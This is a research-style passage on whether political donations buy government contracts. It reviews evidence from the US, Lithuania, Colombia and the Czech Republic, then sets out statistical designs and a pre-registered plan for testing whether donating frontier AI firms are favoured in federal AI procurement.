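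If winning politicians do valuable favors for their donors, investors should bid up a donor's shares when its candidate wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that donors' shares did no better after their candidate narrowly won than after their candidate narrowly lost. They also found no benefit when they looked separately at governors, senators, or smaller and larger firms.

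A second test used betting markets to track Senate candidates' chances during the campaign. A firm's share price hardly changed when its candidate became more likely to win. This test is not limited to very close races, but it depends more on investors pricing the news correctly.

Akey (2013) found the opposite in a pre-publication draft of *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*. He studied special elections, which fill vacant seats in Congress between regular elections. Firms that had given to the winner of a close special election did better than firms that had given to the loser, by 1.7% to 6.8% of their stock market value over the three to seven days around the election. He found no such gap when the election was not close and investors would have known the likely result beforehand.

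Fowler and his co-authors rule out an average effect above 0.3% of a firm's value. Akey's lowest estimate is more than five times that, so the two results cannot both describe the typical donation.

Akey chose special elections because each is held on its own, which makes investors' reaction easier to interpret. On a general election night, hundreds of results arrive together and control of Congress may change, which could hide a small effect in a small study. The larger study, however, had enough data to rule out an effect of even half of one percent. Special elections are also rare, and many firms give to the same candidate, so one unusual week could move the share prices of many donors at once. In a small sample, an estimate usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be exaggerated.

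The studies may also have measured different relationships. Akey considers his estimates too large to result from a donation of a few thousand dollars. The firms in his data spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to members of Congress, and a third employed a former government official. Donors in special elections may have had unusually close ties to the candidates. For ordinary corporate donations, the larger study deserves more weight.

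Its result is compatible with real favoritism in contracts. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.3% is $30 million, or 3,000 times the $10,000 that its PAC could give a candidate. At a 10% margin, the extra $26.6 million in renegotiated contracts from the 2016 draft would bring such a company $2.7 million in profit, or 0.03% of its value. A gain that small would not be detectable in the share price, and investors may not know about it on election night. The Brazilian gains were even smaller and went mostly to modest-sized construction firms.

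Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch add that no individual, not even the chief executive, would gain enough to justify a personal gift to the company's PAC. That is less clear for the founder of a very valuable AI company. Someone who owned 5% of a $500 billion company would gain $75 million if its value rose by 0.3%, three times Greg Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. However, 0.3% is the largest effect consistent with the data, and the best estimate was close to zero.

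A politician's help may also fail to produce a contract or grant. Akey describes the case of John Thune, who had lobbied for a railroad company and taken a donation from it before he narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004. He then added a provision to a transport bill that let the company apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding, but the agency that reviewed the application rejected it as too great a risk to taxpayers.

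### Presidents, appointees and super PACs

The design needs many separate races, and a presidential election is only one. If 500 firms had backed the winner and 500 the loser, a single, effectively random result would have sorted all 1,000 firms into the two groups. The result would also change budgets, policies and thousands of appointments at once.

Politicians may also favor donors because they already agree with them, which makes the effect of donations hard to isolate. According to Kellogg Insight (2017), energy companies had given nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's campaign. Spenkuch pointed out that Trump had supported the industry from the start, so nobody could know whether he would have acted differently without the money. The same problem applies to AI donors under a president who already wants agencies to adopt AI quickly.

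The design also can't measure the effect of gifts made after an election, because there is no group of donors whose recipient narrowly lost. Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. came after Trump had won, as did gifts to the inaugural fund and the White House ballroom.

A defense secretary is not elected, and a close Senate confirmation vote is a poor substitute for a close election. Party leaders count votes beforehand and can delay a vote they expect to lose, so even a one-vote outcome is not close to random. If the Senate rejected the nominee, the president would also fill the post with someone else. An appointee's unexpected death or departure would be more useful. A researcher could compare firms with ties to that official before and after the event, as Brogaard and colleagues did with local politicians, though one official would provide only one case.

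The evidence on Brazilian mayors shows that a change of elected executive can alter who sells to a government. This fits the stronger association that Fazekas and colleagues found in the US agencies closest to the president. Neither finding indicates how large the effect of a gift from an AI company executive would be.

Super PACs raise a different problem, because a single group may spend on dozens of races. If one backs 20 candidates in close races and 11 win, every firm that gave to it has the same score of 2, so a researcher can't compare these firms. Comparing donors to Leading the Future with donors to Public First would not solve this, since the two networks differ in politics as well as luck. A close-race test of AI super PACs would therefore have few independent cases. Most of the candidates are also running for Congress, where only some members have much influence over what agencies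 buy.

Firms also choose which races to enter. *Betting on the right horse* uses data on US House elections from 1974 to 2024 and finds that corporate contributions rise in districts where the incumbent has died. Such deaths tend to make the next race more competitive. Firms that give in close races may therefore want favors more than the average donor does. This would not bias a comparison between narrow winners and narrow losers, but its result might not apply to firms that mostly support safe incumbents.

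The sums are also far larger than those these studies cover. Brogaard and colleagues left super PACs out of their data. The Public Affairs Council, a trade association whose members include companies with PACs, cites the stock-price study as evidence against corrupt exchanges, but acknowledges that the study had limited data from after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way for super PACs. The council also remarks that buying policy is "asking a lot of $10,000 per election cycle". Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. was 2,500 times that amount.

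## Using changes in rules and audits

A change in the rules on donations may show whether officials favor a firm because of a gift its executives made after an election, which close elections cannot show. If donors win contracts on merit, a ban on donations should not affect how often they win, so if they win less often after a ban, officials were probably favoring them.

Other changes can work in a similar way. A higher contribution limit lets donors give more, stricter purchasing rules leave officials less room to choose a favorite, and a letter warning of oversight makes favoritism riskier. Because firms do not choose when these changes happen, using them reduces the problem that firms may donate when they already expect more work.

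### Lithuania's ban on corporate donations

On 6 December 2011 Lithuania passed a law that barred companies from giving to parties and campaigns from 1 January 2012. Baltrunaite (2017), in *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, used about 600,000 bids for government contracts between 2008 and 2013 to compare past donors with other firms before and after the ban. The method is difference-in-differences:

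Win_ict = α + β₁Donor_i + β₂Ban_t + β₃(Donor_i × Ban_t) + γX_ict + e_ict

- Win_ict is 1 if firm i won contract c in year t, and 0 if it bid and lost.
- Donor_i is 1 for firms that had donated, and Ban_t is 1 from 2012 onwards.
- β₁ is the donors' advantage before the ban, β₂ is the later change for all firms, and β₃ is the extra change for donors.
- X_ict stands for other measured factors, such as the type of purchase, and e_ict for everything else.

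Suppose donors won 50% of their bids before the ban and 47% after it, while other firms went from 42% to 44%. Then β₃ is −3 minus 2, or −5 percentage points.

In Baltrunaite's preferred version of the model, which has firm fixed effects and a separate trend for each industry, β₃ was −4.8 percentage points. The published article, Baltrunaite (2020), also reports a fall of five points. Before the ban, donors were about 6.5 points more likely to win than firms of similar size, age and industry, so the ban removed most of the advantage that those features could not explain.

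The method assumes that, without the ban, the two groups' chances of winning would have moved in parallel, as they did for the 40 months before it. Baltrunaite also tested a false start date, January 2010, and found no significant change.

The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected donors differently from other firms at the same time, and the evidence for this is weaker. Lithuania held a parliamentary election in October 2012, and donors might have lost contracts because their allies lost office. But donors' win rate began to fall early in 2012, and it fell for donors to both the governing parties and the opposition. The estimated fall was 2.8 points before the election and 5.9 points after it, so the election could explain part of the later drop but not all of it. The same law also gave parties much more public money, which may have made them less dependent on donors, so the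 estimate measures the effect of the whole reform.

Firms can also act before a rule takes effect. Companies made 158 donations in the last weeks of December 2011, after parliament had passed the ban on corporate donations. Baltrunaite found no sign that the first-time donors among them gained or lost from the ban.

Donors and other firms also compete for the same contracts, so when a donor loses one, another firm usually gains it. In the example above, donors' win rate fell by only three points, but the gap closed by five. Baltrunaite infers that donations had misdirected 5% of contracts, but donors made only about 27% of bids, so the study's averages suggest closer to 2% or 3%.

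The Lithuanian favoritism would have been hard to detect with a screen for warning signs. Most purchases were open auctions that went to the lowest bidder, and donors' losses came in auctions with several bidders. Before the ban, donors had won by narrow margins more often than other winners did. This fits the idea that officials told donors about rivals' bids, which would let a donor bid just below the next-lowest price. Donors cut their bids by an estimated 24% after the ban. If the whole cut was due to the ban, donations had been costing Lithuania almost 1% of GDP.

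### A contribution limit that jumps at 25,000 voters

In Colombia, the amount that a mayoral campaign may raise depends on the number of registered voters. In 2011 the limit was 58 million pesos (about $17,000) in municipalities just below 25,000 voters and 110 million pesos (about $32,000) in those just above. A single donor could give up to 10% of the limit. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2020) compares municipalities on either side of the cutoff. This is again a regression discontinuity, but the cutoff is in registered voters instead of vote margin.

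The winner's donors received about 3.3 more contracts each where the limit was higher. Their contracts were 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget, and more likely to need extra time. The two largest donors each supplied about 13 percentage points more of the winning campaign's money under the higher limit, while smaller donors gave about the same. Gulzar and his co-authors conclude that mayors felt more pressure to repay the few people who had paid for much of their campaign.

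The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate is about 12 times the paper's comparison average of 0.28 contracts, and a few donors with many contracts could account for much of it. The paper describes a donor in the town of Amalfi who gave the mayor's campaign $3,000 and later signed 86 contracts worth more than half a million dollars, only five of them after a competitive tender. The rise in the total value of donors' contracts was not statistically significant.

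The design works only if nothing else relevant changes at 25,000 voters and nobody adds names to the electoral roll to push a town over the line. Gulzar and colleagues found no unusual number of towns just above the cutoff, and towns on both sides had similar populations and budgets. Hidden donations are a greater threat. If campaigns with a low limit leave some donors out of their reports, contracts that go to those donors will look like contracts to non-donors, and the low limit will seem more effective than it is. The researchers' checks suggested that missing donors did not drive the results.

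### Letters to Colombian mayors

In a later project, *Pay-to-play*, Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño (2025) randomised oversight. They first linked donors in the 2015 and 2019 mayoral elections to 6.8 million contracts. After donating, individuals and firms became 28% more likely to win contracts, and the contracts were worth 17% more. Cost overruns became 5% more frequent and 9.2% larger. These effects lasted for up to eight years, and donors to the runner-up gained too.

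Overruns occurred in 5.7% of donors' contracts and 9.9% of other contracts, so a raw comparison would have given the opposite impression. The researchers instead measured how each donor's results changed after the donation. But a builder who decides to start working for the town may donate and begin bidding in the same year, and the bidding alone would increase the builder's contracts. The comparison group makes this problem worse because it includes many people, estimated from the census, who had never held a contract and may never have wanted one.

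The randomised trial avoids this problem. The researchers worked with Colombia's Inspector General, who can investigate and punish officials, and with journalists and two civil society groups. In municipalities where candidates had reported at least one donor in the 2023 election, they randomly assigned mayors to groups six months into their terms. The control group received either nothing or a neutral letter. The other mayors received a letter about the rules on contracting with donors, which bar a donor from contracts if it gave more than 2% of the candidate's spending limit.

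Some letters showed that a copy had gone to the Inspector General, some showed that one had gone to journalists, and some showed no copy to anyone. Some also included a full or partial list of the town's donors and their recent contracts.

Only letters that mentioned the Inspector General and included a list had an effect. Donors in those municipalities were 30% less likely to receive contracts than donors in the control group, the value of their contracts was 4.3% lower, and their cost overruns were 6% lower. The effect was strongest for people who had funded the sitting mayor, and there was none for donors from earlier elections. With so many versions of the letter, one might appear to work by chance, but theory would predict an effect from this version because it combined a credible threat of punishment with the evidence needed to carry it out.

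Random assignment shows that the letters caused the fall, but it doesn't show that every lost contract had been a favor. A nervous mayor might drop a donor who was the best supplier and had given a legal amount. The lower overruns suggest that at least some of the lost contracts had been poor choices.

The researchers also built an economic model to predict the effects of wider reforms. In the model, a complete ban on donations, perfect enforcement of the existing rule and a waiting period for donors all fail to improve overall welfare, because productive donors leave the market. That prediction is somewhat at odds with the study's own finding that financially weaker firms were more likely to donate, and with the fall in Lithuanian donors' prices.

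### Stricter purchasing rules in the Czech Republic

A government can restrict officials' choices instead of restricting donations. Many countries let officials use simpler procedures for purchases below a certain value, known as a discretion threshold. The Czech Republic lowered its threshold for construction contracts from 20 million to 10 million koruna (about $470,000) in April 2012, then raised it to 50 million in October 2016. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that the stricter rules lowered final prices, but loosening them later had no effect on prices. The stricter rules did not lower prices for contracts that went to politically connected firms.

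One explanation is that officials and connected firms found a way around the new rules. But the finding may not be robust, because slides for the same project, *Discretion and Political Favoritism* (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, 2024), reported that connected firms' prices also fell after the 2012 reform.

A second Czech study, *The One and Only* (Titl 2025), reached a similar result. From April 2012, officials had to cancel any open tender that received only one bid and start again. The study compared purchases that had previously attracted one bidder with purchases that already had competition. The rule lowered prices by 6.1% of the estimated cost, with no sign of worse quality. Prices did not fall for politically connected firms or firms with anonymous owners, although Titl calls this evidence only suggestive.

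That caution is justified. The 2023 version, *The One and Only* (Titl, 2023), put the general fall at about 10%. Its most demanding model estimated a fall of 5.4 percentage points for connected firms, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true fall could have been as large as for other firms. The study did not detect a saving among connected firms, but this does not show that there was none.

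The lower threshold and the ban on single bids both took effect on 1 April 2012. Each study attributes a fall in prices to one of them, but some of the fall may be due to the other.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the general link between discretion and favoritism. Ferenc Szucs of Stockholm University found in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* that a Hungarian reform giving officials more freedom over contracts below a certain value led to higher prices and better-connected contractors. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2018) found that an Italian reform raised the share of town contracts that went to firms with a local politician among their managers or shareholders. In *Political Donations and the Allocation of Public Procurement Contracts*, Titl and Geys (2018) found that donating to a party that took power benefited Czech firms only in purchases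 with less restrictive procedures.

Discretion is not always a problem. *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025) found that negotiated purchases in Italy were associated with corruption only where officials had also limited competition.

### How officials adapt to thresholds and bans

Officials can often choose which side of a threshold a contract falls on. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) measures how often this happens in Colombia, where the thresholds depend on each public body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage. A cluster of contracts that moves with the threshold must be a response to the rule rather than a preference for round numbers, which stay the same from year to year.

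Between 2015 and 2026, public bodies in Colombia made 49,631 more purchases just below the limit for small purchases than a smooth pattern would imply. They also made 3,157 more than expected just below the higher limit, above which a full tender is normally required. The purchases that officials had kept under this higher limit attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, against 7 for those just above it. Almost half later grew past the limit, because the law lets officials enlarge a contract by up to 50% after the award.

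These figures show that officials avoid competition, but they may do so to save time. Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño (2025) found a link to donors, whose contracts clustered around such limits more than other firms' did.

Officials adjust their timing too. In the four months before a presidential election, Colombia forbids most direct contracting, in which officials choose a supplier without competition. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that direct contracting fell by 95% during the ban but roughly tripled in the two weeks before it. They detected no net change over the whole cycle. Small purchases rose by 18% during the ban, so some of the work moved to another procedure. A researcher who compared only the weeks before and after the ban began would greatly overstate its effect.

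### Rule changes that could help to test US AI contracts

Several US changes could support similar studies. Some have already happened, and others would need a decision by Congress or an agency.

| Change | Comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| A department moves the choice of winner from appointees to career staff | Donors' share of its awards before and after, against a department that kept its rule | New leaders may change budgets and priorities at the same time |
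| A state changes its pay-to-play law, as New Jersey did in 2023 | Donors' share of state contracts, against states with unchanged laws | Donors may switch between recorded and hidden gifts |
| The government raises an approval threshold | Donors' and other firms' contracts between the old and new thresholds | Officials can adjust a contract's value |
| Agencies start requiring bidders to disclose political spending, at different dates | Agencies that have started, against those that have not | Disclosure may tell officials whom to reward |
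| Inspectors general send notices to randomly chosen buying offices | Offices that receive a notice, against those that do not | Officials who oversee both groups may become careful everywhere |

The change in the approval threshold offers the easiest test, because the records already exist. Fazekas and colleagues found that donors' contracts crowded just above the old $12.5 million threshold. If appointees' involvement caused this, the crowding there should have disappeared after the government raised the threshold to $20 million. New crowding above $20 million would be weaker evidence, since $20 million is a round number. Few AI contracts are likely to fall near either value, so this would test for favoritism towards donors in procurement generally rather than in AI procurement specifically.

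State laws could provide more cases, but states often adopted the strictest ones after a scandal. Officials may become more careful after a scandal whatever the law says, so a fall in donors' contracts could be a response to the publicity. New Jersey's loosening of its law avoids that problem, but it came when governments had barely begun to buy frontier models, so a study would have to look at technology suppliers more broadly.

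Congress would have to lift its bans on requiring disclosure before a duty to disclose could be phased in agency by agency. Agencies should then start in random order, because if the most scandal-prone ones started first, their donors' results might have changed even without the duty.

The FEC's loss of its power to fine donors in May 2025 is hard to use as another natural experiment, because the Pentagon signed its first agreement with OpenAI a month later and the administration was urging agencies to adopt AI. A rise in donors' contracts could have come from either the FEC's loss of power or the government's push to adopt AI.

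A randomised notice would give the clearest answer. An inspector general could use public FEC filings to list the donors among an office's suppliers, without the agency having to ask bidders for anything. In Colombia the letters went to the mayors who controlled the contracts. A US version would need to reach both the contracting officer and any appointee who can influence the purchase. If one appointee oversees many offices, the researchers should randomise by appointee.

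## Adapting the methods to a few large AI firms

The studies of Brazilian elections compared thousands of donor firms, and Fazekas and colleagues used almost half a million US contracts. A study of frontier AI can compare only four to nine firms. Many of the same comparisons are still possible, but the small number of firms limits how strong the evidence can be. An investigator can calculate that limit before collecting any data.

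### Why the usual methods weaken

Denford and colleagues found that 87% of the firms in a set of 1,743 AI contracts held only one or two. A firm with one contract adds nothing to a comparison that uses firm fixed effects. The frontier firms' main awards also came in batches. The Pentagon gave four firms awards with the same ceiling in 2025, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight firms on a single day. If officials decided on each batch as a whole, the eight agreements are closer to one decision than to eight separate tests of whether donors do better.

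Deciding which firms count as donors to the president's side is also hard. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. A person who gives to a network such as Leading the Future supports both parties at once. The head of Public First Action said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that some OpenAI staff have given to the group. Counting every employee's gift would therefore also put OpenAI on both sides of the contest between Leading the Future and Public First.

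AI products also change quickly. Fazekas and colleagues grouped donations by two-year congressional term, which would cover several generations of AI models. A firm that deserved to lose a contract in January could deserve to win one in June. Grouping by quarter helps, but each quarter contains few purchases.

### An exact test with four firms or nine

In a permutation test, a researcher lists every way an outcome could have been distributed among the firms and counts how many match the donation record at least as closely as the real outcome does. The calculation is exact, so it works with very few firms.

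Suppose four AI firms sell similar models, an agency excludes one of them, and that firm is the only one that did not donate to the president's side. This donor coding is hypothetical, since the real firms and their executives gave different amounts to different groups. If donations had no influence and the agency was equally likely to exclude any of the four, it would have picked the non-donor with probability 1/4. In general, if an agency excludes k of N firms and they are the only k non-donors, the probability of that match by chance is:

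p = k!(N − k)! / N!

| Firms | One excluded firm, the only non-donor | Two excluded firms, the only two non-donors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 7 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 9 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/36 = 0.028 |
| 20 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/190 = 0.005 |

Adding Anthropic to the eight firms that signed the May 2026 agreements gives nine firms to compare. With nine firms, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in nine. Bringing that probability down to 0.05 takes 20 firms, and Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, ask for 20 comparison units in addition to the affected one. A second exclusion would help far more than a few extra suppliers.

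The test also depends on the agency being equally likely to exclude any of the firms. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that such tests are exact when the treatment is randomly assigned, but agencies don't choose which suppliers to exclude at random. The nine firms include Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and Oracle, which mainly sells databases and cloud services. Neither was likely to have a dispute with the Pentagon over how the department could use a frontier model. If only four firms could have had that dispute, the relevant probability is 1/4 again.

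It also matters when the investigator chose the donor coding. Suppose the investigator notices an exclusion and then checks three unrelated traits, each of which singles out one of the nine firms. The chance that at least one trait singles out the excluded firm is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30%.

### Why thousands of orders do not add firms

Counting each task order, an individual purchase that an agency makes under a larger agreement, as a separate observation does not remove these limits. Nine firms with 1,000 orders each would give 9,000 rows of data, but all of a firm's orders share the same donation record, so there are still only nine ways to choose which firm is the non-donor. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, describes tests that reassign the treatment, here donation status, across whole groups rather than single observations.

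More orders do make each firm's average more precise, but only up to a point. If firms' underlying averages vary with variance σ_f² for reasons unrelated to politics, and single orders vary around them with variance σ_o², the variance of a firm's observed average over n independent orders is:

σ_f² + σ_o² / n

Suppose the outcome is the price an agency pays relative to the commercial price, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between firms and 50 points between one firm's orders. With 100 orders per firm, the firms' observed averages have a standard deviation of 11.2 points. With 10,000 orders per firm, it is still 10.0, because extra orders don't remove the differences between firms.

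Standard software can report effects that don't exist when only a few units are affected. Alvarez and his co-authors simulated data with no real effect, one affected unit and 100 comparison units. A common test that should have reported an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. The regression fits a single affected unit perfectly, so the test treats that unit's outcome as if it had no random variation. With five affected units, the false-alarm rate was still 15%.

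### Designs that could work

| Design | Data | Main assumption | Likely sample | Result that would count against capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with more and fewer appointees | AI orders by agency; the appointees above each buying office | Without donations, donors' products would suit both kinds of agency equally well | Up to 28 agencies | Donors' share of orders is no higher where appointees have more control |
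| Timing of gifts and appointments | Dates of gifts, officials' arrivals and contract actions | Nothing else that helps the firm changes at the same time | A few large gifts; about 18 months of OpenAI's sales | Sales stay on their earlier path |
| Similar software suppliers | Quarterly sales by cloud, cybersecurity and data firms to the same offices | The AI firm's sales would have changed as its matches' did | One to four AI donors and perhaps 50 suppliers | The AI donor's growth is near the middle of the suppliers' range |
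| Synthetic control | The same sales, over many earlier periods | A weighted average of unaffected firms shows what the AI firm would have sold | One firm, with few earlier quarters | The firm's sales stay close to the weighted average |
| Close 2026 races | Vote margins, AI groups' spending and later contracts | Something close to luck decided the winner | A handful of races and two main networks | Donors sell no more after narrow wins than after narrow losses |

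These results count against capture only if the estimates are precise. If donors' estimated share of orders is the same in both kinds of agency but the margin of error is 30 percentage points, the data are consistent with either serious favoritism or none.

Comparing agencies is the most promising design, because they choose among the same models. A model that is better for everyone should sell well everywhere, so its quality cannot easily explain why it sells better only under political appointees. Fazekas and colleagues estimated that the association between donations and closed purchasing was about 2.5 times as large in the most politicised agencies as in the least. The number of agencies is also less of a constraint than the number of firms. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann 2018) presents a test for comparing groups that performs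 well with as few as three affected and three unaffected groups.

The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and nearly all of their potential value, so it could decide the result of the comparison alone. Counting each agency once would prevent this. The comparison also needs to account for geography. Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, in *Agency Design, Favoritism and Procurement in the United States*, argue that politicised agencies favor firms in electorally important places as well as firms with party connections, so an award to a donor may reflect the firm's location in a swing state rather than its donations.

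Adding more agencies to the analysis does not fully make up for having few firms. If OpenAI were the only donor and sold better in executive departments than in regulators, the reason could be that its product suits departments better. The investigator should repeat the analysis leaving out one firm at a time, and treat any result that depends on one firm as a finding about that firm.

Timing is easier to study but gives weaker evidence. If a firm has a one-in-four chance of a new contract action in any month, the chance of at least one in the three months after a gift is 58%, even if the gift had no effect. A better test compares the change in contract activity after the gift with the change after every other possible date. OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement in June 2025, which gives 18 months of records up to November 2026. The lowest p-value the test could produce is therefore 1/18,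 or 0.056. The months are also not interchangeable, because federal AI spending has been growing fast and agencies tend to spend heavily in September, before their fiscal year ends. A gift made in August would often precede new awards anyway.

The appointment of an official with ties to a firm may be more informative than a gift, because several departments can gain or lose such officials on different dates. But a new official usually brings new priorities, so analysts should compare the firm's sales with those of rivals that offer similar products but lack the tie.

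Because there are few frontier AI firms, researchers can compare them with the larger pool of software suppliers. *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations* (2019) develops tests for studies that match one or a few affected units with similar ones from a large pool. If an AI firm that made political donations had faster sales growth than 50 comparable suppliers, the probability of that ranking by chance would be 1/51, or about 0.02. But this is valid only if the AI firm's sales are no more erratic than a typical supplier's. A young AI company's government sales may triple or collapse within a year, while a database vendor's may barely change, so the AI company could easily rank first or last without any political influence.

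### Synthetic control when rivals gain

A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison firms, with weights that make it follow the affected firm's past sales as closely as possible. If Y_jt is firm j's sales in period t, the estimate of what firm 1 would have sold is:

Ŷ_1t = Σ w_j Y_jt, where the weights w_j are at least zero and add up to 1

The gap between firm 1's actual sales and this average is the estimated effect of the gift or exclusion. For an exclusion, the gap shows how much business the firm lost but not why officials excluded it.

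According to Tax Policy Center's *The synthetic control method as a tool*, the event being studied must not affect the comparison group. This condition fails when one AI firm's customers move to its rivals. Suppose an excluded firm's sales fall from $100 million to $20 million, its three rivals split the lost $80 million equally, and the synthetic control weights the three equally. The rivals' average sales rise by $26.7 million, so the estimated loss is $106.7 million instead of $80 million. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) offers a correction, but it requires more than half of the comparison units to be unaffected, and here all three rivals gained sales. Cloud or cybersecurity firms would be safer comparisons.

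The affected firm must also resemble some weighted average of the others. No weighted average of smaller firms can match the sales of the largest, although growth rates or market shares may be easier to match. A short history is harder to fix. The Pentagon announced its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and banned the company's services the following March, leaving less than three full quarters of data. With so few points, many different sets of weights would fit the period before the ban well but give different estimates of its effect. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that careless use of the method can produce misleading estimates, and this history is probably too short to use it at all.

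### Close races in 2026

White's *Election results* lists 16 competitive general-election races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups spent money, but far fewer are useful for studying AI firms. Twelve of the 16 had a declared winner on 4 November, and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) describes the money in each. Three of these drew only cryptocurrency money, and in four the AI money came from groups outside the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Of the other five, only South Carolina's Senate race and Colorado's 8th District seem to have drawn money from either network after the primary.

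Calling a race competitive is also a forecast, and a race that looked close may end with a wide margin. The networks mostly avoided races that were expected to be close anyway. Bot Mutiny summarises an Intercept analysis from late October, which found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Even a clear election result may not show whether an AI firm gained an ally in office. The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in New York. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Researchers could use these races as cases for interviews and document requests, but there are too few for a regression discontinuity design.

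### Measuring model quality

A donor may win because its model is better, so most of these designs need some measure of quality.

Benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test questions, are the obvious measure of quality. The investigator should use the score of the version on sale when the office decided, on a test that resembles the office's work. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model summarises benefit claims, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Some suppliers, such as Reflection, had no public model to score when the Pentagon chose them. Warren asked what tests the department runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. In its announcement, the department had cited usage as evidence of success, saying that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts. Usage is a poor measure of quality,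 because staff use whichever model their agency provides.

Commercial prices can help measure a model's quality, since private customers will usually pay more for a better model. But these prices also fall when a developer finds a cheaper way to run a model or wants to take customers from a rival. The government's own price cannot be used this way. Agencies paid $1 for ChatGPT because OpenAI chose to offer a discount, and if the claim is that a donor got better terms, the price is part of the outcome being studied.

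A security approval shows that a product meets a real government requirement. The May 2026 agreements, for example, concerned networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's categories for classified data. But an appointee could speed up a donor's approval, so the investigator should use an approval as a measure of quality only if it predates the gift. Later approvals should be studied as possible benefits of the gift.

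The best measure of quality would be a blind test in which the agency's staff compare answers to tasks from their own work without knowing which model produced them. If a donor's model won such a test before the award, quality would be a strong explanation for why the donor won the contract.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

No measure captures everything that makes a model useful. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher calculates how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to erase the result. In its simplest form:

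estimated gap = effect of donations + γδ

Here δ is the donors' hidden lead in quality and γ is how much the outcome rises with each point of quality. Suppose donors' share of orders is 12 percentage points higher than expected, and each extra point on a 100-point quality scale raises a firm's share by 0.8 percentage points. Donors would need a hidden quality lead of 15 points to explain the whole gap. If experts agree that the best and worst models on offer differ by only 6 points, quality could explain at most 4.8 percentage points of the gap.

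Often nobody knows γ or has a natural scale for quality. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, explains a widely used alternative, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both donations and outcomes that a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. Let R² be the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that donations explain after the controls, and let f² = R² / (1 − R²). Then:

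RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

If R² is 10%, the robustness value is 28%. A hidden factor that explained all the remaining variation in outcomes would need to explain only 10% of the variation in donations.

When donations vary only between firms, analysts should calculate the robustness value from firm averages. A firm's hidden quality cannot explain why two of its own orders differ, so including the differences among those orders makes a result look more fragile than it is. When Strezhnev corrected a study of sea-level rise and public opinion in this way, its robustness value rose from 7.4% to 12.7%. Treating orders as independent makes a result look both too vulnerable to hidden factors and too certain statistically.

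Whether 28% is reassuring is a matter of judgement, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says of sensitivity measures in general. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that the bias from measured factors need not indicate the bias from unmeasured ones, so the common shortcut of checking whether the hidden factor would have to be stronger than a measured one, such as company size, can mislead. In AI, quality could plausibly be the strongest factor, so a hidden factor that explains 28% is not far-fetched.

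The permutation test can include a similar check. Suppose the agency was Γ times as likely to exclude the non-donor as any other given firm, for reasons unrelated to donations. With N firms, the probability of a match becomes:

p = Γ / (Γ + N − 1)

With 20 firms and Γ = 1, the probability is 0.05. If a contract dispute made the non-donor twice as likely to lose its place, the probability would rise to 0.095. With nine firms, it would rise from 0.11 to 0.20.

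### A plan fixed before the data exist

Many of these choices could change the result, so the investigator should publish them with a date before seeing the purchases. The plan below covers AI assistants for unclassified office work, because several firms sell them and many agencies have similar needs. The large gifts are already public but the 2027 orders are not, so nobody can adjust the definition of a donor to fit those orders.

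The sample would reveal only strong favoritism. Suppose 12 executive departments and 12 agencies with more independence buy assistants, and donors' share typically varies by 20 percentage points between agencies of the same kind. The margin of error for the gap between the two groups is then about 17 points, so the plan is to look for a gap of at least 20 points.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Do donors get a larger share of orders in executive departments than in more independent agencies? |
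| Orders | All orders for general-purpose AI assistants signed in 2027, including those through resellers |
| Data | GSA and agency order records, requested in April 2028, after the 90-day delay on defense data |
| Firms | Every developer whose assistant agencies can order on 1 January 2027, including any that an agency later excludes |
| Donor | A firm that gave, with its founders, top executives and their spouses, at least $5 million to MAGA Inc., the inaugural fund or the president's own projects between the 2024 election and the end of 2026 |
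| Reason for $5 million | A lower limit would count the common $1 million inaugural gifts and make most large firms donors |
| Separate checks | Gifts to networks that fund both parties; legal settlements; gifts of unknown size |
| Outcome | Donors' share of each agency's licensed users |
| Main estimate | Average share in executive departments minus average share in the other agencies, counting each agency once |
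| Test | Shuffle the two agency labels 10,000 times and count how often the gap is at least as large |
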